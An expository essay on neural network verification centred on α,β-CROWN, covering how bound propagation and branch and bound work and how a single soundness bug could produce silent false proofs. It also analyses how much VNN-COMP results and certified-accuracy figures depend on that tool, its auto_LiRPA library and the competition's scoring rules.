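# Reliance on a single neural network verifier, and what happens when the verifier is wrong

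## What a verifier claims and how bound propagation supports the claim

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a neural network behaves as required on every input in some region. Engineers want such a proof because testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try, and a network that performs well on average can still fail on an input almost identical to one it handles correctly. The best-known failure of this kind is the adversarial example, an image altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but which the network labels differently.

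Before 2017, dedicated verification tools could handle networks with perhaps 10 or 20 hidden units. The field now has standard file formats, an annual competition and about a dozen active tools. One of them, α,β-CROWN (also written alpha-beta-CROWN), has won the competition every year since 2021, and many published guarantees rely on its results or on the software library it is built on. An error in this program could therefore undermine a good deal of work. How serious the error would be, and how anyone would notice it, depends on what the program claims and on the calculations that support the claim.

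### Two things to prove

An image classifier is a network that reads pixel values, scores each possible label, and picks the label with the highest score. If every pixel value in a correctly labeled photograph x* can change by at most a small amount ε, the possible images form a box around x*. Local robustness means that the network gives every image in the box the same label as x*. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) writes this property in the form that most tools use. For each rival label, f(x) is the correct label's score minus the rival's score, and the property holds if f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in the box.

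The box contains too many images to test one by one. An image in CIFAR-10, a common set of small test photographs, has 3,072 colour values. If each value can stay the same or move one brightness level up or down, the box contains 3^3072 images, a number with more than 1,400 digits.

The other standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype used 45 small networks to choose advice for the aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved several properties of these networks, and researchers have used them to benchmark later tools. Each network has five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and five outputs, one score per advisory. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Between the inputs and outputs are 300 rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass a positive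 number through unchanged and turn a negative number into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, a worked example for MATLAB users, presents property 6 in the usual list, under which the network advises "clear of conflict" if the intruder is sufficiently far away. Katz and colleagues also proved that the network never gives this advice when the intruder is close and on a collision course. The region in such a property is a box of aircraft states, with a lower and an upper limit for each of the five inputs. The property does not refer to a particular photograph or flight, so it is closer to an ordinary safety requirement than local robustness is.

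### Verdicts

A specification consists of an input region and an output condition. In VNN-LIB, the field's file format, the output condition describes a violation of the property being checked. An input in the region that meets this condition is a counterexample. For property 6, a counterexample is an aircraft state in the region at which some other advisory scores lower than "clear of conflict". For the photograph, it is an image in the box for which another label scores higher than the correct one.

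The names of the verdicts follow from this convention, and they confuse newcomers. "Unsat", short for unsatisfiable, means no counterexample exists, so the verifier has proved the property. "Sat" means the verifier has found a counterexample. "Unknown" means it has established neither, usually because time ran out. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for control engineers by the α,β-CROWN developers, uses the friendlier names "verified", "falsified" and "unknown" for the same three outcomes.

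A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fast and Complete* that this means one can always trust a "yes". A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property. Either is easy to achieve without the other. A program that always prints "unknown" is sound, and one that always prints "unsat" (meaning the property holds) is complete. Szász and colleagues give a more realistic example, a program that searches for adversarial examples and declares the property true if it finds none. This program is complete, but a failed search doesn't prove the property.

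The verdicts differ greatly in how easily an outsider can check them. A sat verdict comes with an input, which anyone can run through the network to see whether the output violates the property. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers run each submitted counterexample through ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks. The check takes one pass through the network and uses none of the verifier's code.

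An unsat verdict normally comes with nothing to check. The program may have computed millions of intermediate numbers to reach it, but it discards them. Part of the reason unsat verdicts are hard to check is that, as Katz and colleagues showed, even simple properties of ReLU networks pose an NP-complete problem. Such problems have short evidence for a "sat" answer, but nobody knows of evidence for "unsat" that is always comparably short. An outsider who doubts an unsat verdict therefore has to trust the calculation or look for a counterexample, and failing to find one settles little.

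### From intervals to lines

The calculation behind most unsat verdicts today is bound propagation. It computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on a network's output by passing limits through the layers. A network small enough for mental arithmetic shows every step. Let x lie anywhere in [−1, 1], and let

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

This network has one input, two hidden units and one output, the same shape as the toy network Katz and colleagues use to explain their method. Only the first hidden unit is active when x is positive, and only the second when x is negative, so y is |x| and its true range is [0, 1]. A verifier has to compute limits on y from the weights, without being given this range.

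The simplest way to bound the output is interval arithmetic. Each unit's input lies in [−1, 1], so its output lies in [0, 1], and the sum of the two outputs lies in [0, 2]. The lower limit is exact, but the upper limit is twice the true maximum because interval arithmetic doesn't account for the fact that the two units can never both output 1. A verifier that uses only intervals would therefore have to answer "unknown" when checking y ≤ 1.5, even though it is true. In a deep network, this looseness compounds from layer to layer.

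Linear relaxation keeps track of the dependence by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines over the range of its input z, from l to u. Unlike intervals, these linear bounds can cancel when they are combined.

- If l ≥ 0, the unit is always active and equals z exactly.
- If u ≤ 0, the unit is always inactive and equals 0 exactly.
- If l < 0 < u, the unit is "unstable" and needs a genuine enclosure. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line passes through the origin, ReLU(z) ≥ αz, with a slope α anywhere from 0 to 1.

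Both units in the example are unstable with l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is 0.5z + 0.5. The first unit receives x and the second receives −x, which gives ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 and ReLU(−x) ≤ −0.5x + 0.5. Adding the two inequalities cancels the terms in x and leaves y ≤ 1. This bound is exact, and it immediately proves y ≤ 1.5.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, turned this into a procedure for networks of any depth, which they called CROWN. It works backwards from the output:

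1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's units.
2. Replace each unit by one of its two lines. For an upper bound on the output, a unit with a positive weight takes its upper line and a unit with a negative weight takes its lower line. For a lower bound the choice is reversed.
3. Substitute the formula that expresses those units' inputs in terms of the layer before, and collect terms.
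4. Repeat until only the network's input x remains, which leaves a bound of the form a·x + b.
5. Evaluate a·x + b at the worst corner of the input box.

Step 5 needs no search. For a lower bound, it sets each coordinate with a positive coefficient to its lower limit and each coordinate with a negative coefficient to its upper limit. Li and colleagues compare the amount of computation in the whole pass to that in computing a gradient, the routine operation in training a network. Graphics processors run the pass very fast.

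The lines for a unit depend on l and u, which are bounds that the verifier must also compute. CROWN computes them by treating each hidden unit as the output and running the same procedure on the part of the network before it. A bound on the final output therefore depends on a pair of earlier bounds for each hidden unit. If one of those pairs is too narrow, any line drawn from it may cut through the function it should enclose.

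### Slopes, splits and branch and bound

The free slope α appears in the lower bounds. With slopes α₁ and α₂ for the two units, the example gives y ≥ α₁x − α₂x. Slopes of 1 and 0 give y ≥ x, which is true but only guarantees y ≥ −1 on the box. Equal slopes cancel and give y ≥ 0, which is also true and much more useful because it is exact.

Zhang and colleagues set each slope to 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, because this minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. On the box [−1, 1], the rule sets both slopes to 1 and the bound is exact, though this is partly luck. If the box shrinks to [−0.9, 1], the first unit still gets slope 1, but the second unit's input now runs from −1 to 0.9, so it gets slope 0. The bound falls to −0.9, even though the box is smaller and the true minimum is still 0.

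Xu and colleagues replaced the rule with a search called α-CROWN, which adjusts all the slopes in the network using gradients, much as one trains a network. On [−0.9, 1] it would bring the two slopes together and recover y ≥ 0. It also improves the bounds on hidden units, so it can give tighter bounds than a linear programming solver, an older and slower tool that has to keep those inner bounds fixed. If the search stops early or gets stuck, the result may be weak but is still sound, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a true bound.

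If the best slopes still leave a property undecided, the verifier uses branch and bound. It splits the region into parts, bounds each part separately, discards those on which the property holds, and splits the rest again. The property holds on the whole region once it holds on every part. Li and colleagues give this loop for splitting the input box, which suits networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu. MathWorks' settings for property 6, taken from the developers' configuration file, process 1,000 parts at a time. An image with 3,072 inputs has far too many dimensions to split this way, so the verifier splits on hidden units instead, with one case in which a chosen ReLU is active and one in which it is inactive. In each case that unit becomes a linear function and needs no enclosure.

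After splitting on units, plain bound propagation can lose the conditions that the splits place on the input. In the example, if the first unit is active and the second inactive, then x ≥ 0 and the network reduces to y = x. Plain bound propagation ignores the condition x ≥ 0, so it minimizes x over the original box [−1, 1] and returns −1. This bound is worse than the 0 that equal slopes gave before the split, and there are no units left to split or slopes left to tune. A verifier built this way could run forever without proving y ≥ −0.5 on this branch. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with plain bound propagation is incomplete in general, because it can't tell when a combination of splits is impossible. They fixed this by calling a linear programming solver on cases that remained undecided, which in their experiments they did once 12,000 undecided parts had accumulated.

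Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a remedy that needs less computation. They put the split condition back into the bound as a penalty with an adjustable weight β ≥ 0. Where x ≥ 0, the term −βx is never positive, so y = x ≥ x − βx. With β = 1 the right-hand side is 0, and the bound is exact again. With β = 3 it is −2x, whose minimum over the box is −2, so the bound is loose but still valid. As with the slopes, any permitted value is safe, so the search for a good one can be rough. If two splits contradict each other, the penalties can push the lower bound up without limit, which shows that the case is empty. The method, β-CROWN, thus restores completeness without an outside solver, at least for ReLU networks. However, it guarantees an answer only given unlimited time, since n unstable units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

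These refinements can greatly increase the number of properties a tool can prove. On one small convolutional network for handwritten digits, Wang and colleagues proved robustness for 15.8% of 1,000 test images with CROWN alone and for 72.7% with β-CROWN and branch and bound. Attacks showed that at most 73.2% could be robust, so only 0.5% remained undecided. On a network for CIFAR-10 photographs, the proved share rose from 21.5% to 46.5% of 200 images, but attacks ruled out robustness only above 65.0%, so 18.5% of the images had neither a proof nor a counterexample.

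Li and colleagues describe the usual order in which α,β-CROWN combines these methods. It first attacks by following gradients from a large batch of candidate inputs towards a violation, and reports sat if it reaches one. If the attack fails, it runs one round of bound propagation, which may be enough to reach a verdict. If not, it starts branch and bound, with further attacks on the smaller parts, until it reaches a verdict or runs out of time.

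### A missing intercept

Now suppose a programmer mistakenly leaves the constant term out of the upper line. The program then uses 0.5x and −0.5x for the two units instead of 0.5x + 0.5 and −0.5x + 0.5. These sum to 0 for every x, so the program concludes that y ≤ 0 on all of [−1, 1], but the true value at x = 1 is y = 1.

If a user asks this program whether y can exceed 0.5, its upper bound of 0 rules that out, so it prints "unsat". A correct program prints the same word when asked whether y can exceed 1.5. The faulty program gives no warning, does not crash, and shows no odd-looking number. It even looks better than the correct one, since its bounds are tighter and it finishes sooner. An error in the opposite direction, such as a constant of 0.6 where 0.5 belongs, would give y ≤ 1.2, which is true but weaker than the correct bound. The developers might well notice that error, because their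 tool would fail to prove properties it used to prove. An error that produces false proofs raises the tool's score on any benchmark where nobody knows the right answers, so ordinary efforts to improve results do not remove it.

In this small example the attack stage would hide the bug. Half of the inputs in [−1, 1] have |x| > 0.5, so almost any search finds a violation before the program uses the faulty bound, and the program correctly prints "sat". The bug causes a wrong verdict only where a counterexample exists and the attack misses it. If a network is robust around most photographs, a faulty verifier that reports it as robust will be correct in most cases, even though its bounds don't justify the verdicts. A long record of plausible unsat verdicts is therefore weaker evidence of soundness than it looks.

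### What has to be right

The papers behind α,β-CROWN contain proofs of soundness. Li and colleagues state a theorem for the backward pass, and Wang and colleagues state one for branch and bound with β. I see no reason to doubt these theorems, and the example above does not contradict them, because they assume valid lines and the faulty program draws invalid ones. But the theorems cover the algorithm, not the program that produces the verdict. According to the competition report's description of one benchmark, verifiers, like any other software, "may contain bugs".

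A good part of that program can be wrong without any risk of a false proof. The attack can miss, the search for α and β can stall, and the rule for choosing the next split can choose badly, and the price is time or an "unknown". For an unsat verdict to hold, all of the following have to be right:

- The file parser, which reads the specification. Ladner and colleagues note that the first version of VNN-LIB had no well-defined syntax and no standard parser, so each team wrote its own and the tools accepted subtly different files. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and shared parsers.
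- The conversion of the network into the form that the verifier analyses. For property 6, MathWorks rescales the weights of the first and last layers, rescales the input limits to match, and multiplies the outputs by −1, so that the lowest score becomes the highest. One solver option then has to change from "max" to "min". A user who rescaled the network and forgot the input limits could get a flawless proof about the wrong region.
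- The relaxations, one for every operation that the network uses. ReLU needs three cases. For a sine, Li and colleagues need different lines depending on whether the curve bends down, bends up or does both over the interval, and their list of supported operations runs to several dozen.
- The bookkeeping of splits. The loop that Li and colleagues print reports success when its list of unproved parts is empty. A part that drops off the list by mistake, before anything has bounded it, looks exactly like a part that the program has proved.
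- The external solver, where the tool uses one. α,β-CROWN hands some smaller networks to a mixed-integer programming formulation, and for certain benchmarks it requires Gurobi, a commercial optimisation package whose source code outsiders cannot inspect.
- The arithmetic. The theorems speak of real numbers, while the program computes with 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point numbers and rounds at almost every step.

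## How much rests on α,β-CROWN, and how that shapes which guarantees are made

Any verifier can fail in the ways just listed, but the same fault would do more damage in α,β-CROWN than in another tool, because so many published results come from it or from the library that computes its bounds. Part of this dependence is easy to measure, since the organisers of the field's competition publish every tool's verdict on every instance (one network, one specification and one time limit).

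### Six wins in a row

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run every year since 2020. Illinois ECE's *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* dates the first work on α,β-CROWN to the same year. The team, led by Huan Zhang, first competed in 2021. *β-CROWN*, the project page for the method behind that entry, reports that the entry beat 11 other tools. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues list the team's wins up to 2025 in *Clip-and-Verify*, and Ladner and colleagues report a sixth win in a row, in July 2026.

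Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report the 2025 results in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The table lists the four leading tools of 2026 alongside their 2025 results on the regular track, the competition's main ranking.

| Tool | Points, 2026 | Properties proved, 2026 | Points, 2025 | Properties proved, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1566.9 | 1,493 |
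| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | did not exist | did not exist |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1228.4 | 1,074 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 1430.2 | 1,382 |

A benchmark is a set of related instances and is worth at most 100 points. The track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24, which raised the maximum from 1,600 points to 2,400, so the two years' totals are not comparable. In 2026 α,β-CROWN came first or tied for first on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. It did the same on all six in the extended track, which is made up of benchmarks that fewer than half of the teams voted for.

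Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built with an AI coding assistant, came close, with 35 fewer proofs than the winner. The two tools proved the same number of properties on 17 benchmarks and differed only on the other seven. NeuralSAT, third by number of proofs, had 343 fewer than the winner.

### Where a second proof exists

Guarantees for some well-known problems depend little on α,β-CROWN. Five tools proved the same 139 ACAS Xu properties in 2026, so a reader who distrusts α,β-CROWN can rely on the other tools' proofs instead.

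On the lsnc_relu benchmark, by contrast, only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved anything, although the network has just 275 parameters. The benchmark is about the stability of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Engineers show that a controlled system settles down by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy and falls along every path the system can take. The benchmark combines a neural controller with a trained Lyapunov function, and each instance covers a ring of states between two levels of that function. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 of the 80 properties and found counterexamples to the other 12. PyRAT and NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, found a few counterexamples but proved nothing.

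On VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, α,β-CROWN was the only tool to prove all 18 properties. Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. These totals don't show whether PyRAT or NeuralSAT proved the two that Vibecheck left undecided, so other tools may together have proved all 18. There is firmer evidence of reliance on α,β-CROWN from a benchmark of image classifiers trained to be robust. The organisers' running times for that benchmark include at least two properties that only α,β-CROWN proved, one after 298 seconds and one after 481.

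In 2025, α,β-CROWN was more often the only tool to prove a property than in 2026. No other tool reached any verdict on lsnc_relu, so all 68 proofs depended on it. On ReluSplitter, a benchmark of networks rewritten into equivalent ones that are harder to verify, α,β-CROWN proved 151 properties and the other tools reported 89 proofs in total, so at least 62 properties had no second proof. On NN4Sys, a set of networks for databases and video streaming, it proved all 194 properties and the runner-up proved 120. In 2026, Vibecheck proved 184 of the 194 and matched α,β-CROWN on that year's version of ReluSplitter.

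One new entrant thus supplied a second proof for many results that had only one. The value of a second proof depends on what the two tools have in common, which the rankings don't measure.

### The library underneath

α,β-CROWN gets its bounds from auto_LiRPA, an open-source library that automatically derives linear bounds for networks written in PyTorch, a standard package for building neural networks. Verified Intelligence, the group Zhang leads, publishes both programs. An error in auto_LiRPA can affect every program that calls it, including those whose users have never run α,β-CROWN.

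One of these is SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote as a deliberately minimal entry for the 2026 competition. It searches for a counterexample, and if it finds none, it calls auto_LiRPA to compute a CROWN bound and then an α-CROWN bound. It proved 544 properties this way. If SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN agree on a property, that is poor evidence that auto_LiRPA bounded the network correctly, because both used it.

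Other entries use similar mathematics in their own code. Bright, from the University of Kent, implements CROWN-style bounds in JAX, an alternative to PyTorch, and Vibecheck tunes the slopes of ReLU relaxations as α-CROWN does. PyRAT, NNV and the Munich tool CORA rely mainly on other geometric shapes to enclose a network's possible outputs. NeuralSAT's competition entry describes a logical search combined with an "abstraction-based theory solver" but names no library for the bounds. One would have to check its source code before counting its 1,639 proofs as independent of auto_LiRPA.

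Engineers can also use α,β-CROWN through MATLAB. Since release R2026a, MathWorks has offered a package that passes verification problems to the Verified Intelligence code. A "verified" result from this package is an α,β-CROWN verdict, whatever the MATLAB function is called. For ACAS Xu property 6, MathWorks notes that the result agrees with a separate example that splits the input region with an adaptive mesh. That comparison is useful, but it covers only one property of one small network.

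Research on neural control also uses α,β-CROWN. In its 2025 competition entry, the tool's team reports that Clip-and-Verify, a new method for discarding parts of the search, cut the running time by over half on neural Lyapunov functions from work by Haoyu Li, Xiangru Zhong and colleagues on controllers that stabilise a system. Proof is central to this work because a simulation can show a drone settling down from many starting states, but showing that it does so from every state in a region needs a verifier.

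### What a certified accuracy rests on

The most common published guarantee for image classifiers is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness. For a 2026 benchmark, Kaulen trained six classifiers with MTL-IBP, which mixes training on adversarial examples with training on interval bounds. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the results. The last column of the table below adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy.

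| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Certified plus timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
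| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

In the first row, each colour value may change by up to two of its 255 brightness steps. The verifier proved robustness for 6,604 images and timed out on 658. For the remaining 2,738, either the network misclassifies the original image or the box around it contains a counterexample. If every verdict is right, the true robust accuracy (the share of images that the network classifies correctly throughout their boxes) is therefore between 66.04% and 72.62%.

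The upper end of this range depends on counterexamples, which are easy to check, while the lower end depends on 6,604 unsat verdicts from one program. A soundness bug can only make the published figure too high. If a bug had produced 300 false unsat verdicts, the lower end would drop to 63.04%, while 72.62% would remain a valid upper limit. A reader who didn't trust any of the unsat verdicts could conclude only that the robust accuracy is at most 72.62%.

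Timeouts cause a different problem, even if α,β-CROWN has no bugs. At ε = 2/255, the wide CNN-7's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the ordinary one's, but its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%. That range overlaps the ordinary network's, so the wide network may well be the more robust of the two. The ranges also overlap in the other two pairs. Comparing networks by certified accuracy therefore partly compares how well they suit the verifier.

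The six certified accuracy figures together depend on 25,257 unsat verdicts, more than twelve times the number α,β-CROWN produced on the regular track. The competition ran other tools on 60 of Kaulen's 60,000 problems. On those 60, α,β-CROWN proved 27 properties, Vibecheck 22 and NeuralSAT 16. Vibecheck also found a counterexample in 4.2 seconds on one instance where α,β-CROWN reached no verdict, so a different search can quickly settle at least some undecided cases.

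### Networks altered to fit

Which operations a tool can bound also affects which guarantees researchers attempt. If the auto_LiRPA library lacks an operation, the user has to write and register a class containing the operation's bounds, according to the library's *Custom Operators* page. This takes skill, and a mistake in the class could make every later proof about the network worthless, so it is often easier to change the network.

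The α,β-CROWN team did this in several of the benchmarks it proposed:

- For vision transformers, image classifiers built on the same attention mechanism as language models, the team replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. It also kept the networks to two or three layers.
- For YOLO, a well-known object detector, it replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one.
- For NN4Sys, it replaced a tree of small networks with one larger network, because verifiers could not handle the step that chooses between branches.
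- For lsnc_relu, it replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them.

The last change most affects what the result means, because a proof on lsnc_relu is about the imitation. Extending it to a physical drone would require a separate bound on the difference between the two. A competition needs problems that several tools can attempt, and many of α,β-CROWN's rivals support fewer operations (Bright handles only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs). α,β-CROWN can itself bound trigonometric functions, so its limits don't explain the change.

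### Properties written as boxes

Most of these guarantees also use a box as the input region, which keeps the computation in the last step of CROWN small. MathWorks' function defines the box by one lower and one upper limit per input. The first example in auto_LiRPA's quick-start guide also uses a box, although the user can choose another way of measuring distance.

Real-world changes to an image seldom fill a box, meaning a set in which each pixel varies independently within its own range. In the MetaRoom benchmark, a robot's camera slides or turns while it looks at an object. The movements are tiny, on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. A single number describes each movement, so the possible images form a curve in a space of 5,376 pixel values. The specification replaces this curve with a box, using the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes and allowing every combination.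 The simplification is sound because a proof for the box also covers the curve. But the box also contains a vast number of images that no camera position would produce, and a counterexample among them may have no practical meaning.

The safeNLP benchmark covers safety-related text, such as a user asking a chatbot whether it is human. It generates rewordings of a sentence, converts each into a list of 30 numbers and draws the smallest box around the results. The box contains points that correspond to no sentence, and it may leave out rewordings that nobody generated. A proof that the classifier is right throughout the box therefore doesn't show that it is right about every way of asking the question.

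One way around the problem is to put a second network in front of the classifier. In the dist_shift benchmark, a generative network turns a few numbers into slanted versions of a handwritten digit, which the classifier then classifies. A small region of those numbers describes a realistic change. The guarantee covers the images the generator can make, and whether these match real slanted handwriting has to be tested.

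### What the file format could express

The specification language also had limits. VNN-LIB 1.0, the competition's format until 2026, could not express linear relations between quantities, or properties that involve two networks or two runs of one network. This excluded some natural requirements, such as "raising this input never lowers the output", which compares two runs, and "the compressed network gives the same advice as the original", which compares two networks.

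Researchers worked around this by building part of the property into the network. LinearizeNN concerns a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft, and the property is that the controller's output stays close to a simple linear formula in the inputs. The format couldn't relate outputs to inputs, so the proposers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output and a layer that applies the formula. The power engineering benchmark ml4acopf uses a network that predicts how to run an electricity grid. The physical limits to check involve sines and cosines, which the format lacked, so the proposers added the checks to the network as extra layers. In both cases the verifier has more operations to bound, and if the added layers contained a mistake, the verifier's proof could be valid but would cover a different property from the one intended.

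VNN-LIB 2.0 allows nonlinear operations and several networks in one specification. Every regular-track benchmark in 2026 came in both the old and new versions, so the new format did not yet change what most tools had to prove. Four new benchmarks, all in the extended track, came in version 2.0 only. Of the thirteen tools in the competition, five produced proofs on one of these, a nonlinear cruise-control problem. Four produced proofs on another, isomorphic ACAS Xu, where α,β-CROWN proved 46 properties, PyRAT 40, Vibecheck 34 and CORA 28. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck reached any verdicts on a third. For now, the move to richer properties has reduced the choice of verifier.

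### Training for the verifier

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. The bounds from auto_LiRPA are differentiable, so a training program can calculate how each weight affects them and adjust the weights to tighten them. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, the 2020 paper by Kaidi Xu, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues that introduced the library, used this to train networks on Tiny ImageNet and a reduced ImageNet. Earlier methods of this kind could not handle so many classes.

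This is a reasonable way to build a network that must be proven safe, but it ties the network to one family of bounds. An unsound bound would be especially harmful here because training lowers the reported worst-case error. If a faulty relaxation made some weights look safer than they are, training would tend to move the network towards those weights. I infer this from how training works and know of no documented case. Kaulen's six networks are less exposed to this risk because they were trained using intervals, and α,β-CROWN was applied only afterwards.

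### Benchmarks from the tool's own developers

The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular-track benchmarks in 2026: NN4Sys, vision transformers, lsnc_relu, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, YOLO and SoundnessBench. These seven contain 1,006 of the 3,373 instances and account for 731 of α,β-CROWN's 1,982 proofs. They account for a much larger share of its lead, contributing 265 of the 343 proofs by which it leads NeuralSAT and 26 of the 35 by which it leads Vibecheck.

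Five more of those 35 come from Kaulen's certified-training benchmark, in which he measured a problem's difficulty by how long α,β-CROWN ran on it. For each network he picked two problems that the tool had solved within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three on which it had timed out.

Rival teams voted the seven benchmarks into the main ranking, any team can propose its own, and Kaulen's selection deliberately includes 18 problems that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve, so it would be wrong to call the choice of benchmarks rigged. A group that works on difficult networks will naturally propose them. The choice still affects the results, though. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the α,β-CROWN team removed the images that plain CROWN could verify, which leaves those where CROWN's later refinements matter. SuperSimple, which has few of these refinements,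 proved nothing on either benchmark.

For the vision transformers, the team also removed images for which an attack found a counterexample. The team acknowledges that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal soundness problems. In 2026 the tool ACT reported all 200 of these properties as proved, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and took first place because no tool produced a counterexample. Either ACT made a large advance on this one benchmark or some of its verdicts are unfounded, and the benchmark can't show which.

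### The distance to language models

Parameter counts are a poor guide to what verifiers can handle. VGGNet16 has 138 million parameters, but some of its 18 properties let only a single pixel change. Other large networks in the competition have as few as two inputs, which makes it practical to split the input region into small pieces. The vision transformers have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and 3,072 inputs, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of their 200 properties, which let each colour value change by at most one brightness step.

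GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over two million times as many as the larger of these transformers. The properties we would want to verify are also harder to specify for language models. A box around a photograph approximates "the same picture, slightly altered", but nobody has an agreed way to write "the same request, differently worded" as a region, let alone "a harmless answer" as an output condition.

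The competition's closest benchmark to language is safeNLP, in which a language model converts sentences to numbers and a network with one hidden layer of 128 units sorts them into two classes. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 1,080 instances. The guarantees cover only the small classifier, not the language model. *ZonoGPT* (Duong, Le and Nguyen, 2026), from the developers of NeuralSAT, begins work on verifying large GPT models, a goal the field is still working towards.

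### The case for one shared tool

There are good reasons to concentrate effort on a single verifier. Writing sound relaxations for dozens of operations is slow, specialised work, and a repair to auto_LiRPA benefits every program that uses it. The library's documentation invites users to contribute new operators so that others need not write them again. The code is open, so outsiders can read the relaxations, which they can't do with PyRAT. Having more users also makes it more likely that someone will find a wrong answer and report it.

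A field of many small tools would have weaknesses too. Agate, a one-person entry in 2026, had a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. Its developer has since fixed the bug and extended the tests, but few other people could have caught it beforehand.

How far these advantages protect α,β-CROWN is less certain. Far more users will notice a crash or a missing operator than a false proof. A famous tool also may not have a large or stable group of maintainers. The VNN-COMP (2021) award certificate names nine developers at four universities. The 2026 competition team also has nine members, all at the University of Illinois, and Zhang is the only person on both lists. Others contribute outside the competition, but much of the knowledge of why the code was written the way it was may have left with earlier students.

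Counts of wins and proofs can't establish how much depends on α,β-CROWN, because false proofs also raise the counts. SobolBox, a tool that samples a network's outputs and bases its verdicts on the range of those samples, returned 1,122 unsat verdicts on the regular track in 2025, more than PyRAT did. Its author describes such verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". The counts also don't show how many engineers use α,β-CROWN or whether any product in service depends on one of its proofs.

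α,β-CROWN's winning competition record applies to a particular version of the program. The team publishes that version in a separate repository, meant only for reproducing the competition results, and asks everyone else to use the main version.

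## How competitions judge the verdicts, and where tools have disagreed

VNN-COMP ran 13 verifiers on more than 3,600 instances in 2026, so it is an obvious place to look for wrong answers. The organisers don't know the right answer for most of those instances, so their scoring rules catch some kinds of error much more reliably than others.

### Ten points or minus 150

The rules were the same in 2025 and 2026 apart from how the organisers check counterexamples. A tool earns 10 points for a correct verdict, whether it proves a property or finds a violation, and loses 150 points for a wrong one. It scores nothing if it answers "unknown", crashes or runs out of time, and it gets no bonus for speed.

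Without known answers to check verdicts against, the organisers require a tool that claims a violation to prove it. The table shows how this rule applies in each case.

| Verdict | Evidence available to the organisers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| sat | A counterexample that passes their check | 10 |
| sat | No counterexample, or one that fails the check | −150 |
| unsat | No valid counterexample from any tool | 10 |
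| unsat | A valid counterexample from another tool | −150 |

An unsat verdict therefore counts as correct unless a competitor refutes it within the time limit, which is 20 seconds per instance on safeNLP and 116 seconds on ACAS Xu. This is sensible because only a sat verdict comes with something to check. A majority vote would be worse. Most tools time out on hard properties, so there would often be no majority, and where several tools shared a bug, their wrong verdict would count as correct. Some benchmarks have known answers, and Ladner and colleagues suggest using them as the ground truth in future competitions.

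The penalty is meant to make a false proof expensive, but how expensive it is depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a tool prints "unsat" without having proved anything, and let q be the probability that another tool refutes it. The expected score is

10(1 − q) − 150q = 10 − 160q,

which is positive as long as q is below 1/16, or 6.25%. A verdict can be very likely to be wrong and still have a small q, if the counterexamples are hard to find. Nobody has to cheat for this to matter. A bug that turns undecided cases into false proofs raises a tool's score in just the same way, provided that rivals refute fewer than one in sixteen of them.

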